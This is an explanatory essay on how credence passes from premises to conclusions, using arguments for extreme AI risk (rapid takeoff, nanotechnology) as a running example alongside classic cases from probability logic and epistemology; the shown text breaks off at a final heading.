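# Premises, conclusions and credibility in arguments for extreme AI risk

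## The rule that premises should be more plausible than the conclusion

Some AI researchers and philosophers argue that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Many people who encounter the argument find its conclusion hard to believe, and some find the steps leading to it even less believable. Their reaction raises an old question in logic and epistemology about how credible an argument's premises must be compared with its conclusion.

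In a short 2022 answer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, José Luis Ricón of the blog Nintil wrote that an essential rule of argument is that "the premises have to be more plausible than the conclusion". Ricón said that two common ideas in arguments for AI risk, "foom" (a very sudden leap in AI ability) and nanotechnology, make many people "switch off".

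The comment drew on *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay from the same month in which Ricón (2022) argued for taking AI risk seriously without relying on either idea. Ricón objected to the order in which people present the case. Most people who reject homeopathy have never read its journals, and Ricón thinks they need not read them unless they have some reason to expect to change their minds. Someone new to AI risk is in the same position when a person recommends a book on nanotechnology by the engineer Eric Drexler. The newcomer doesn't believe in nanotechnology of that kind, so won't read the book and won't see the evidence for it. Ricón suggested starting with what the average person already accepts about computers (they are fast, they remember a great deal, they can out-plan people) and arguing first for the modest conclusion that AI risk is worth taking seriously, leaving timelines and the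 size of the risk for later.

The discussion had started with a newcomer who came across foom early on, found it absurd and dropped the subject. Another reader accepted Ricón's point but said that, in their admittedly limited experience, few people in AI safety use such far-fetched arguments in outreach. The newcomer conceded that their first impression, formed by reading online, might have been untypical. The thread did not settle how common the problem is. It also conflated a rule about what makes an argument good with an observation about what makes people stop listening, even though people may ignore a good argument out of boredom or prejudice and listen closely to a bad one.

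### The parts of an argument

An argument starts from one or more claims, its premises, and offers them in support of another claim, its conclusion. Walton (1992), in *Rules for Plausible Reasoning*, a paper on how to weigh arguments that fall short of proof, uses an everyday case that runs roughly as follows:

1. Smoke is rising from the university.
2. If smoke is rising from the university, the university is on fire.
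3. So the university is on fire.

The argument is valid, which means that its conclusion must be true if all its premises are true. Validity concerns only the link between the premises and the conclusion. If the smoke comes from a fog machine in the drama department, the second premise is false, but the argument is still valid. It is no longer sound, because a sound argument is a valid one whose premises are all true. Its conclusion could still be true, since there might be a fire in the basement. *Good Arguments*, an online critical thinking tutorial from the University of Hong Kong, lists inferring that a conclusion is false because a premise is false as a common mistake.

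Many good arguments are not valid. The tutorial's example is that no baby has ever understood quantum physics, so Kitty's baby will not either. This argument is strong even though a prodigy is conceivable. Most arguments about future technology also support their conclusions without guaranteeing them. We can still put them in the same form as valid ones by writing out the step from evidence to conclusion as another premise and asking how far to trust it. Walton does something similar when he gives the rule of inference its own plausibility value and treats it as another premise.

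People rarely know that a premise is true. They have a credence in it, which is how probable they think it is, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone who sees a dark plume over the campus might give the first premise a credence of 0.95 and the second 0.7, because the plume could come from a fog machine or a barbecue.

Ricón's rule adds a comparison to the ordinary advice about premises. *Good Arguments* requires premises that are true, plausible and relevant, that do not beg the question (roughly, assume what they should prove), and that support the conclusion validly or strongly. The tutorial counts premises as plausible if one has good reasons to believe them, so each premise passes or fails on its own. Ricón's rule requires the premises to be more plausible than the conclusion. Most people would not call a premise with a credence of 0.3 plausible, but it is much more plausible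 than a conclusion with a credence of 0.01.

### Foom and nanotechnology

The two ideas that Ricón picked out involve three terms.

*Rapid takeoff* is a jump from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI within days to months. Its informal name is "foom", and a textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA notes that writers often use "FOOM", "fast takeoff" and "hard takeoff" interchangeably. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "fast" more narrowly, only for a takeoff that lasts minutes, hours or days, and calls one that lasts months or years "moderate".

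Predictions of foom usually rely on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each gain speeds up the next. The claim that this process will happen is separate from the claim that it will be fast, because it could take decades if each gain took much more work than the last.

*Advanced nanotechnology*, as Drexler proposed it, would consist of machines built atom by atom that could manufacture goods and copy themselves. Arguments for AI risk use it to explain how a program with no body could quickly gain overwhelming physical power.

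Ricón groups such ideas under the label "sci-fi", which covers future inventions whose workings nobody can yet foresee clearly. The Nintil essay adds that the label does not mean impossible. Their weakness as premises is therefore a matter of degree. A listener who cannot rule out self-copying machines may still find them a poor starting point for an argument.

### Three readings of the rule

Ricón's sentence leaves open who has to find the premises more plausible, and whether they have to do so before hearing the argument or after weighing all the relevant considerations. Depending on how one fills these gaps, the rule is a limit on what to believe, a limit on what one argument can contribute, or advice about audiences.

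**The belief reading.** A conclusion should never be believed more than its premises. If a woman gives a credence of 0.7 to the claim that smoke means fire, and her belief in the fire rests on an argument with that premise, then on this reading her credence in the fire should not end up above 0.7. Walton has a version of this for what he calls a critical discussion, in which one party tries to persuade another who doubts. The doubter looks for the weakest premise, since that is the easiest way out, and can never rationally rate the conclusion above it. The belief reading turns this into a general ceiling on the credence a person finishes with, whatever else that person may have learned. (Walton does not go so far. He drops the ceiling once a separate line of argument for the same conclusion comes in.)

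On the **support reading**, an argument taken alone gives its conclusion no more support than its premises jointly have. The philosopher Thomas Reid made a similar point in *Of Reasoning* (1785), writing that the evidence of the last conclusion in a chain of reasoning is "no greater than that of the weakest link". The support reading leaves open whether another argument might support the same conclusion.

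The word "jointly" makes this stricter than the proverb. Walton uses two coin flips to show why. The premises are that the first flip will land heads and that the second will, and the conclusion is that both will. Each premise has a probability of one half. The conclusion follows validly, but its probability is one quarter, which is lower than that of either premise. Two premises that are each plausible can be less plausible together, and the laws of probability determine exactly how high a probability the pair can guarantee for the conclusion.

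On the **audience reading**, the oldest of the three, the audience should find the premises more acceptable than the conclusion before it hears the argument. In the *Topics*, Aristotle gives advice for a formal debate in which one speaker, the answerer, defends a thesis and another, the questioner, tries to derive its opposite from what the answerer concedes. He holds that a questioner who reasons correctly works from premises that are "more generally accepted, and more familiar" than the conclusion, and that the answerer should not grant premises that are more widely rejected than the conclusion.

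Aristotle advises that when a premise is relevant to the issue but most people reject it, the answerer should admit that the conclusion would follow, then object that the premise is "too absurd to be admitted". Ricón's listeners respond to claims about nanotechnology in much the same way, but they leave without stating their objection.

In the *Topics*, the standard for premises also depends on the conclusion, and it is lower when the conclusion is incredible. If the answerer defends something that everybody accepts, the questioner must be arguing for something that everybody rejects, and it would be hopeless to insist on popular premises throughout. So Aristotle tells the answerer to grant every accepted view, and any unaccepted view that people reject less than the conclusion.

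The standard also depends on whose opinion counts. If a thesis is commonly accepted or commonly rejected, common opinion sets the standard, but if only the answerer holds it, the answerer's own judgement does. A speaker who defends Heraclitus has to grant and refuse what Heraclitus would. The same argument, word for word, can therefore satisfy the audience reading of the rule with one audience and break it with another.

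An audience's first judgment of a premise can also change. In Walton's account, the arguer tries to support every premise until it is more plausible than the conclusion the other party doubts. Ricón's comment allows for this too. Someone who wants to keep nanotechnology in the argument could support that premise with a concrete roadmap from present knowledge to Drexler's machines.

### How the readings come apart

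Walton's burning university can separate all three readings. He imagines two independent arguments for the fire. In one, a passer-by has reported smoke, and in the other the fire chief has reported a fire. Walton gives each report a plausibility from 0 to 1, and does the same for the step from the report to an actual fire:

| Line of argument | The report was made | The report means a fire | Weaker of the two |
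|---|---|---|---|
| Passer-by | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fire chief | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Walton's procedure is to let each line carry the value of its weakest premise and then to take the better line, so the fire comes out at 0.6. (His plausibilities are rougher than probabilities and do not obey all the same laws, but only their order matters here.)

Someone who has heard both reports rates the fire at 0.6, while the weaker premise of the passer-by's argument is rated at only 0.2. On the belief reading, this is a fault in the passer-by's argument, because its conclusion is rated higher than one of its premises. On the support reading it is not a fault, because that argument contributed no more than 0.2 and the rest came from the chief's report.

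The audience reading depends on how plausible the listener found the conclusion beforehand, which the table leaves out. Suppose a student in the library, before anyone mentions smoke, puts the plausibility of a fire at 0.05. Every figure in the table is higher, so both arguments pass for the student. A firefighter who is already inside the building puts it at 0.99. She may agree with the student about how far to trust passers-by and fire chiefs, but both arguments fail for her because she was surer of the fire than of any of their premises. Yet each argument can lend the same support for her as for the student.

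The readings diverge in the same way for foom, or rapid takeoff. Suppose a listener gives rapid takeoff a credence of 0.05 and, before hearing any argument, gives AI catastrophe 0.001. On the belief reading, an argument that uses rapid takeoff as a premise limits her final credence in catastrophe to at most 0.05. On the support reading, the limit applies only to the credence that this argument can support, and a different argument that doesn't mention takeoff might raise her credence further. On the audience reading, the premise is acceptable because she finds it fifty times as probable as catastrophe, even though she thinks it far-fetched, and Aristotle's advice to the answerer would have her grant it.

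Whether Ricón is right that foom breaks the rule therefore depends on the conclusion. The comment concerned a mild one, that AI risk is worth taking seriously. A listener might well give that claim a probability of 0.3 before hearing any argument, so a premise at 0.05 would be less plausible than the conclusion.

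## How probability passes from premises to conclusion

The belief reading and the support reading both concern the credences a person has after weighing an argument, so we can test them against the laws of probability. (The audience reading concerns credences from before the argument and has more to do with begging the question.)

Suppose a villager wants to know whether the village shop will have bread tomorrow. She reasons as follows:

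1. The baker in the next town will bake tonight.
2. The baker's van will start in the morning.
3. The road to the village will be open.
4. So the shop will have bread.

She is certain that bread will arrive if all three premises are true, so for her the argument is valid. She gives each premise a credence of 0.9. How confident must she then be that bread will arrive?

A rule about how probability passes from premises to conclusion constrains a person's credences only if credences ought to behave like probabilities. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, defends that assumption with a horse race. If exactly one of several possibilities must be true, one's credences in them should add up to 1. Mary breaks this law by thinking that each of three horses is as likely as not to win. Given that opinion, she can reasonably accept a bet on a horse that pays her £12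 if it wins and costs her £10 if it loses. If she takes this bet on all three horses, she wins £12 once and loses £10 twice, so she is certain to lose £8 overall. Her only mistake is that her credences add up to 1.5. Edgington grants that real credences are seldom so precise, and that consistency alone is a modest virtue, since consistent credences can still be badly wrong.

### One premise

If a shape is square, it has four sides. It would be absurd to think a shape more likely to be square than to be four-sided, and the same holds for every valid argument with one premise. Call the premise A and the conclusion C. The proof takes three steps:

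- A is true either with C or without it, so P(A) = P(A and C) + P(A and not C). The argument is valid, so A cannot be true without C, and P(A) = P(A and C).
- C is likewise true either with A or without it, so P(C) = P(A and C) + P(not A and C).
- Putting the two together, P(C) = P(A) + P(not A and C). A probability is never negative, so P(C) ≥ P(A).

The extra term, P(not A and C), covers shapes such as oblongs, which have four sides without being square.

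This result is a problem for the belief reading, on which a conclusion can't be more credible than its premise. The proof shows that it can't be less credible either, so anyone who follows both rules must give the two claims exactly the same credence. Ricón's sentence, taken literally, requires the premise to be strictly more plausible than the conclusion. No consistent person who sees that a one-premise argument is valid can meet that requirement.

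### Several premises

We can turn any argument with several premises into an argument with a single premise by joining the premises with "and". The conclusion is then at least as probable as this joint premise, and we still have to work out how improbable the joint premise can be.

It helps to work with uncertainty, which is one minus probability. The claim "A and B" is false whenever at least one of its parts is false. Adding the uncertainty of A to the uncertainty of B counts the cases in which both are false twice, so we subtract them once:

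u(A and B) = u(A) + u(B) − P(both false) ≤ u(A) + u(B)

Each premise of a valid argument adds at most its own uncertainty to the conclusion, so the conclusion's uncertainty cannot exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties. Edgington credits the philosopher Ernest Adams with first seeing why this matters, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Patrick Suppes with first establishing it, in 1966.

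Edgington represents the probabilities of two premises, 0.9 and 0.8, as the lengths of two broken matches lying lengthwise in a matchbox of length 1. The overlap between the matches represents the probability that both premises are true. End to end, the matches would measure 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. The overlap can't be longer than the shorter match, so the probability that both premises are true lies between 0.7 and 0.8.

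The villager will get her bread if nothing goes wrong with the baker, the van or the road, and she gives each a 0.1 probability of failing. In the worst case no two failures coincide, so the probability that something fails is 0.3, and her credence in getting the bread should be at least 0.7. If the failures are independent, the probability that none of them happens is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. In the best case all three only ever fail together, say because a blizzard would stop them all, and the probability is 0.9.

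Logic alone cannot give the villager a floor higher than 0.7. *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (Adams and Levine, 1975) states a partial converse of the sum rule. If an argument needs all its premises, some consistent set of credences makes the conclusion's uncertainty equal to the sum of the premises' uncertainties (or, if that sum is more than 1, makes the conclusion's probability zero). Adams and Levine regard independence as an empirical assumption, so the villager has to know something about vans and weather before she may move from 0.7 to 0.729. This holds even though the worst case can look contrived, since it requires the other premises to be true whenever one is false.

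Invalid arguments set no such minimum for the credence in their conclusions. Edgington compares a school test with a tennis tournament. If your credence is 0.9 that Mary will outscore John in the test and 0.8 that John will outscore Sue, you are committed to a credence of at least 0.7 that Mary will outscore Sue, because marks form a single ranking. The corresponding tennis argument is invalid, since Mary could beat John and John beat Sue, yet Sue still beat Mary. You can therefore hold the same two credences about the tennis matches and consistently have any credence that Mary will beat Sue.

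### A floor without a ceiling

The shop might have bread even if one of the premises is false. If the van breaks down, for example, a neighbour might fetch the loaves, or the shopkeeper might have some in the freezer. The probability that at least one premise is false is 0.271. If the villager thinks there is a 0.2 chance of bread in that case, this adds 0.2 × 0.271, or about 0.054, to the 0.729, so her credence that the shop has bread should be about 0.78.

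The result depends heavily on the backup:

| Chance of bread if some premise fails | Probability of bread |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 |
| 0.2 | 0.783 |
| 0.7 | 0.919 |
| 1 | 1 |

With a backup of 0.7, she is more confident of the bread than of any premise, and her credences are consistent. If she sees loaves in the shop window, her credence in the bread can rise almost to 1 while her opinion of the van stays the same. The belief reading is therefore false as a general rule. It treats doubt about a premise as doubt about the conclusion, which is a milder form of the mistake of inferring that a conclusion is false because a premise is false. Similarly, a listener who gives rapid takeoff a credence of 0.05 can consistently give AI catastrophe a higher one if she thinks there are slower ways for it to happen.

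The exception is when the conclusion entails one of the premises. The one-premise proof then also applies in reverse, so the conclusion can't be more probable than that premise. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, q follows from "p or q" and "either not p, or q", and it entails both of them. If the premises have probabilities of 6/7 and 5/7, the probability of q is exactly 4/7. Few arguments about the future have a conclusion that entails a premise. For example, bread in the shop doesn't entail that the van started.

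The support reading does better. The villager's 0.78 combines 0.729 that rests on the argument (the probability that all the premises are true) with 0.054 that rests on the backup. The part that rests on the argument cannot exceed the probability of the weakest premise, so Reid's remark about the weakest link correctly gives an upper limit, though it is usually too high as an estimate. If three links each hold with probability 0.9, the chain holds with probability 0.9 only if they all break together. Walton's procedure of giving a line of argument the value of its weakest premise makes the same optimistic assumption when we apply it to probabilities. The 0.729 also doesn't measure how much the argument has raised the villager's credence, because she may already have been fairly sure of the bread.

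An argument with several premises can satisfy Ricón's rule as originally worded if we compare each premise with the conclusion separately. Each of the villager's premises, at 0.9, is more probable than her conclusion, at 0.78. But the probability that all the premises are true can't exceed the probability of the conclusion, and here it is lower (0.729 against 0.78). A weak argument can also satisfy the rule this way, because each extra uncertain premise it needs makes the rule easier to satisfy. With twenty independent premises at 0.9, the probability that all are true is about 0.12. If nothing else supports the conclusion, each premise is much more plausible than the conclusion, and the argument is weak.

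### Lotteries and prefaces

The extreme case is the lottery paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* traces to a 1961 argument by Henry Kyburg. Suppose it is rational to believe anything with a probability of at least 0.99, and a lottery has 100 tickets and exactly one winner. Then it is rational to believe of each ticket that it will lose. If it is also rational to combine one's rational beliefs into a single belief, it is rational to believe that every ticket will lose, even though one is certain to win.

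The sum rule explains this. A hundred uncertainties of 0.01 add up to 1, so the floor for the conclusion is zero. A lottery reaches that floor because only one ticket can win, so no two premises fail together. The worst case, which looked contrived in the example of vans and roads, occurs in every such lottery. (If the tickets were independent, each with a 0.01 chance of winning, the probability that all lose would be about 0.37.) The lottery argument satisfies Ricón's rule almost perfectly when each premise is judged separately, since every premise has a probability of 0.99, but its conclusion has a probability of 0.

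In the preface to a 1952 textbook on the foundations of mathematics, Raymond Wilder apologised for the errors in the text, and a 1982 reprint came with three pages of corrections. D. C. Makinson pointed out in 1965 that Wilder presumably believed each statement in the book, yet also believed that they were not all true. Both attitudes seem reasonable. This is the preface paradox, which arises without a lottery or a threshold. If an author makes 300 independent claims and is 99% sure of each, the probability that all of them are true is about 5%.

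Kyburg responded by giving up the principle that if it is rational to believe each of two claims, it is rational to believe their conjunction, and many philosophers agree. One objection is that a paradox is usually a set of plausible claims that cannot all be true, and if it is rational to believe every claim in such a set, it is unclear why anybody should try to solve a paradox. Edgington thinks that degrees of belief remove much of the difficulty. The conjunction of two nearly certain claims is only slightly less probable than either claim alone, which is why the principle looks right, but the conjunction of hundreds can have a probability of zero.

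The villager's premises are less certain than those about lottery tickets, so fewer of them are needed to bring the floor on the conclusion's probability down to zero. If each has an uncertainty of 0.1, ten essential premises are enough. *Degradation in Probability Logic* (Wallmann and Kleiter, 2014) calls this effect degradation. As uncertain premises accumulate, the range of possible probabilities for the conclusion widens, until it runs from 0 to 1 and the premises' separate probabilities no longer constrain the conclusion's. This does not make the conclusion improbable. Ten independent premises at 0.9 still have a joint probability of about 0.35.

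A long list of premises is harmless when the conclusion doesn't need all of them. Suppose the shop orders from three bakers, each with a 0.9 chance of delivering, and any two deliveries are enough. Adams and Levine work out an inference of this form. The conclusion can fail only if at least two premises fail, so each premise's uncertainty of 0.1 counts for half, and the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 0.15. Its minimum probability is therefore 0.85, compared with 0.7 if all three deliveries were needed. If the deliveries are independent, the probability of enough bread is 0.972, so the conclusion is more probable than any of its premises, even without support from outside the argument.

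They also consider a survey that lists 1,000 people as Democrats, with a 2% chance of error in each entry. The probability that all 1,000 are Democrats could be as low as zero. But the probability that more than 900 are Democrats is at least 0.8, however the errors are related.

In the general version of the rule, a premise's weight depends on the smallest set containing it whose removal would break the argument. If the set has one member, the premise gets full weight, and if it has two, the premise gets half. A premise that the argument can do without altogether gets no weight. Adding a premise about self-copying machines to an argument that already works without it therefore does not lower the minimum probability of the conclusion, whatever the effect on the audience.

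### Arguments that fall short of proof

The villager's reasoning is no longer valid if the shop sometimes sells out before she gets there, and most arguments about the future fall short in the same way. To deal with such cases we need conditional probability. P(C | T) is the probability of the conclusion C on the supposition that T is true, where T is the claim that all the premises are true. The *law of total probability* then divides the conclusion's probability between the cases in which T holds and those in which it doesn't:

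P(C) = P(C | T) × P(T) + P(C | not T) × P(not T)

In a valid argument P(C | T) is 1, which reproduces the earlier calculation. Suppose instead that she has only a 0.8 chance of getting a loaf if nothing goes wrong with the baker, the van or the road, and a 0.2 chance if something does. Her credence in getting a loaf should then be 0.8 × 0.729 + 0.2 × 0.271, or about 0.64.

If the villager had no idea of her chances when a premise fails, she could still work out a range for the probability of the conclusion. *A Generalized Probabilistic Version of Modus Ponens* (Sanfilippo, Pfeifer and Gilio, 2017) gives the general case. If P(T) = x and P(C | T) = y, then P(C) lies between xy and xy + 1 − x. For the villager, that is between 0.58 and 0.85. The upper limit is below 1 because the premises might be true and she might still go home without bread. Doubting the premises makes that combination less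 likely, so it raises the limit. If she gave T a probability of only 0.1, the range would run from 0.08 to 0.98.

The same formula applies to the argument from smoke to fire. A person gives a credence of 0.95 to the smoke and 0.7 to the step from smoke to fire. If the 0.7 is the probability of a fire given smoke, the fire's probability lies between 0.665 and 0.715, so it can be slightly above 0.7. With a credence of only 0.5 in the smoke, the fire's probability could be as high as 0.85. Logicians often use a weaker "if", on which "if smoke, then fire" means only that either there is no smoke or there is a fire. A fire entails that claim, so the exception for entailed premises applies and the fire's probability cannot exceed 0.7. Sanfilippo and colleagues note that there are philosophical and psychological arguments for interpreting ordinary conditionals as conditional probabilities instead.

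People tend to leave P(C | not T) out of the formula. Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps gives only the probability of reaching the conclusion by that route, and this applies to multi-step estimates of AI catastrophe too.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

So far the villager has doubted her premises but never her reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the law of total probability to that further doubt. Their subject is scientific reports that put the probability of some catastrophe extremely low. Such a report, they argue, really gives the probability of the catastrophe on the supposition that the report's own argument is sound. What we want to know is:

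P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so we give it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and we think the catastrophe has only a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is flawed. The probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

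For most arguments, the chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide the possible faults into errors of calculation, modelling and background theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units. A modelling error led the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test to expect a yield of 4 to 8 megatons when the actual yield was 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. An error in background theory led Lord Kelvin to put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because his theory left out radioactive heating, which nobody had yet discovered.

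Their main case is the safety of particle colliders. One influential analysis put the risk that a collider at Brookhaven in the United States would produce a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis has about 30 steps. Even if each had only a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the estimated risk. The argument did have a flaw: it relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies under natural bombardment by cosmic rays, but observers will always find that their own planet has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a reassuring argument does not necessarily mean there is danger.

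*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that in the later dispute over the Large Hadron Collider, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of an even smaller probability, below 10⁻⁴⁰, that the collider would create a disastrous black hole. No chain of human reasoning is reliable enough to justify that much confidence by itself.

Additional arguments can help, as they did for the burning university. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis by Mangano and Steven Giddings for combining three arguments. The first is that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If that is wrong, the second gives reasons to think that stable ones could not shed their electric charge as they would have to for the collider to be dangerous. The third, in case that is also wrong, is that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that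 astronomers can still see. If three arguments each had an independent one in ten chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a thousand.

One objection is that this reasoning would forbid every action, since no argument can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. They also accept that their own paper may be mistaken. But even someone who is 90% sure that it is mistaken, and that we should take reports at face value, ought to raise a one in a billion estimate to about one in ten million.

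Doubt about the argument raises these estimates only because they start so low. It likewise lowers very high estimates, and it hardly changes a moderate one if the chance of a flaw is small. The villager might give a 0.1 chance to having overlooked something, such as a public holiday, and a 0.5 chance to bread if she has. Her 0.78 then falls to about 0.75. Claimed probabilities of AI disaster are, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) puts it, "very far from tiny", so a possible flaw can lower them. Suppose someone hears an argument for a 10% risk of catastrophe, gives it a 50% chance of being flawed, and would put the risk at one in a thousand if it is. Their credence should be about 5%.

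## When an argument gives a doubter reason to accept its conclusion

Under the audience reading of the rule, the listener must find the premises more acceptable than the conclusion before she hears the argument. A valid argument with only one premise seems unable to meet this requirement for a consistent listener, because if she sees that the premise entails the conclusion, she already finds the conclusion at least as probable as the premise.

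People often fail to see what follows from their beliefs. Suppose a man gives a credence of only 0.3 to the claim that two people in London have the same number of hairs on their heads. A friend points out that London has millions more inhabitants than any head has hairs, a claim he would give a credence of 0.99. If every Londoner went to a room numbered with their hair count, there would be more people than rooms, so at least two people would have to share one. The conclusion follows from this one premise, which the man found far more plausible than the conclusion before his friend spoke.

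His two credences were in conflict all along, and he now has to change at least one of them. The laws of probability allow him to raise his credence in the conclusion to 0.99, lower his credence in the premise to 0.3, or move both to some figure in between. He should raise his credence in the conclusion, because population figures and hair counts support the premise, while his only reason to doubt the conclusion was a vague feeling that an exact match would be a coincidence.

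Someone with a better reason to doubt a conclusion might reject a premise instead. Philosophers have a saying for this, "one man's modus ponens is another man's modus tollens", which The Secular Frontier's *Draft* (2019) quotes in discussing an argument against theism. Modus ponens is reasoning from "if A, then B" and A to B. Modus tollens is reasoning from "if A, then B" and the falsity of B to the falsity of A.

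An argument can also help a listener who sees every consequence of her beliefs, if new evidence comes with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) takes an example from Crispin Wright. Three hours ago Jones ate a large risotto of poisonous toadstools. So Jones has absorbed a lethal dose of their toxins, and so Jones will soon die. Before hearing about the risotto, a consistent friend might have had a credence of 0.0001 that Jones had absorbed a lethal dose and 0.001 that Jones would soon die. Afterwards she might give both 0.9. She never found the premise more probable than the conclusion, yet she now expects Jones to die because she believes Jones has absorbed a lethal dose. Epistemologists say that her justification *transmits* from the premise to the conclusion.

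Evidence for a premise sometimes cannot give a consistent listener reason to believe the conclusion as well, so it is useful for her to ask whether hers does.

### Begging the question

The philosopher William Lane Craig is best known for defending arguments for the existence of God. Craig (2010), in *Apologetics Arguments*, gives an example of a bad one:

1. Either there is a God or the moon consists of green cheese.
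2. The moon does not consist of green cheese.
3. So there is a God.

Craig believes both premises and the conclusion, and the argument is valid, so it is sound if his beliefs are true. But it gives a doubter no reason to accept its conclusion, because the only reason to believe the first premise is an existing belief in God.

David Sanford's *Begging the Question* (1972) defines the fault relative to the person addressed. An argument put to Smith begs the question if Smith believes one of the premises only because he already believes the conclusion, or if he would believe it only if he already believed the conclusion. If the argument is for God's existence, the first condition applies to a Smith who believes in God, and the second to a Smith who doesn't. The argument can beg the question however probable Smith finds the premise, even if he is devout and puts it at 0.999.

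The fault is harder to spot when real evidence supports the premise. In another of Wright's examples, Jessica and Jocelyn are indistinguishable twins. You see a girl at the door who looks just like Jessica, infer that she is Jessica, and infer from this that she is not Jocelyn. Suppose that before you looked, you gave a 0.1 chance to the girl being Jessica, 0.1 to her being Jocelyn, and 0.8 to her being another girl. Her face rules out the other girls but doesn't favour either twin. Then you see her passport, which names her as Jessica.

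| | Before looking | After seeing her face | After seeing her passport |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is Jessica | 0.1 | 0.5 | nearly 1 |
| She is not Jocelyn | 0.9 | 0.5 | nearly 1 |

Seeing her face makes the premise five times as probable but makes the conclusion less probable, even though the premise entails the conclusion. Her face could make you confident that she is Jessica only if you had a separate reason to rule out Jocelyn, and then you would not need the argument. The passport supports the premise without that separate reason, so its support transmits to the conclusion, although the steps of the argument are the same in both cases.

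Wright (2025), in *So, Was Moore Basically Right?*, imagines someone in an Italian square who wonders whether there is time for another coffee and whether the town clock is accurate. They could reason that the clock reads 10.51, so the time is 10.51, so the clock is accurate. But this reasoning would lead to the same conclusion if the clock were an hour slow.

In Wright's general test, a person is open-minded about the conclusion, meaning that she has no opinion on it, thinks she has no basis for one yet, and is ready to form one if evidence turns up. A valid argument can extend her knowledge only if she can accept the grounds for its premises while still open-minded. Someone who is open-minded about whether the clock works can't treat its reading as good evidence of the time. Similarly, a teacher who thinks the class may have let pressure leak from the apparatus can't announce that the readings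 confirm the hypothesis.

An argument can have an implausible premise without begging the question. For example, a person with no opinion about AI catastrophe can still judge a premise about advanced nanotechnology by examining the physics and chemistry of self-copying machines. Ricón complained instead that the newcomer has seen no evidence for the premise and does not want to look for any. But the premise that advanced AI would defeat every attempt to control it does beg the question if a speaker believes it only because they were already convinced that AI will end in catastrophe.

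An argument can also include a premise that its conclusion doesn't need. Suppose someone argues that Jones has kicked the ball between the posts, so he has scored a goal, so a game of football is taking place. If the linesman then flags for offside, the goal no longer counts, but there is as much reason as before to think that a game is in progress, because the kick supported that conclusion directly. An objection to such a premise can be correct without weakening the support for the conclusion.

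### Moore's hands

The most disputed example of a possibly question-begging argument is in Moore's *Proof of an External World* (1939). Moore claimed to prove that things exist outside our minds by holding up his two hands and saying "Here is one hand" and "here is another". He required that a proof's premises differ from its conclusion, that one know them to be true, and that the conclusion follow from them. His argument seems to meet all three conditions, but many philosophers think it fails.

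Wright's explanation is that Moore's argument resembles the argument about the twins. Moore's evidence is that he seems to see a hand. Wright holds that this experience supports "here is a hand" only for someone who independently has reason to accept that there is a material world. Someone open-minded about the material world would have to be open-minded about whether the experience showed anything. Wright still thinks we are justified in believing that we have hands, because we are entitled to accept without evidence that there is a material world. He thinks our experiences therefore support beliefs about hands, but can't in turn support the belief in a material world.

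James Pryor disagrees. He thinks that seeming to see a hand immediately gives us some justification for believing that there is one, unless we have evidence against trusting the experience. We don't first need a reason to dismiss the sceptic. On this view, Moore's argument transmits justification, but it can't persuade a sceptic, who doubts the material world and therefore has to distrust the experience. *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism* describes this as success at "defense" without success at "offense", and notes that other philosophers think Moore's arguments succeed at both.

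In 2006 Roger White used probability theory against a variant of the proof. Its premise is again that here is a hand (H), and its conclusion is that I am not a handless brain in a vat, fed the hallucination of a hand. Call the vat hypothesis V and the experience E. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

- If V is true, I am bound to have the experience, so P(E | V) = 1.
- By Bayes' theorem, P(V | E) = P(V) / P(E), which is at least as large as P(V). The experience therefore cannot make V less probable.
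- H entails that V is false, so P(H | E) ≤ P(not V | E) ≤ P(not V).

After looking, my credence that I have a hand therefore can't exceed the credence I had beforehand that I was not such a brain. Looking can't rule out that I am one, just as seeing someone's face can't rule out that they are an identical twin, so any confidence that I am not one has to come from somewhere else.

This reasoning depends on the fact that the vat hypothesis predicts the experience of a hand. The bare claim that there is no material world doesn't predict that experience, so the calculation doesn't apply to Moore's original proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is "very controversial" whether that proof transmits justification. Ranalli and Walker (2025), in *Metaphysical ecumenicalism and Moore's proof*, reject the proof on more basic grounds, because they deny that the existence of hands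 entails an external material world.

Moore may have seen the difficulty. In *Moore's Fourth Condition*, Doulas (2026) uses newly discovered archival material to argue that the proof came out of Moore's long struggle with a further condition, which Doulas summarises as the requirement that a genuine proof be capable of extending knowledge.

### Premises more plausible than their negations

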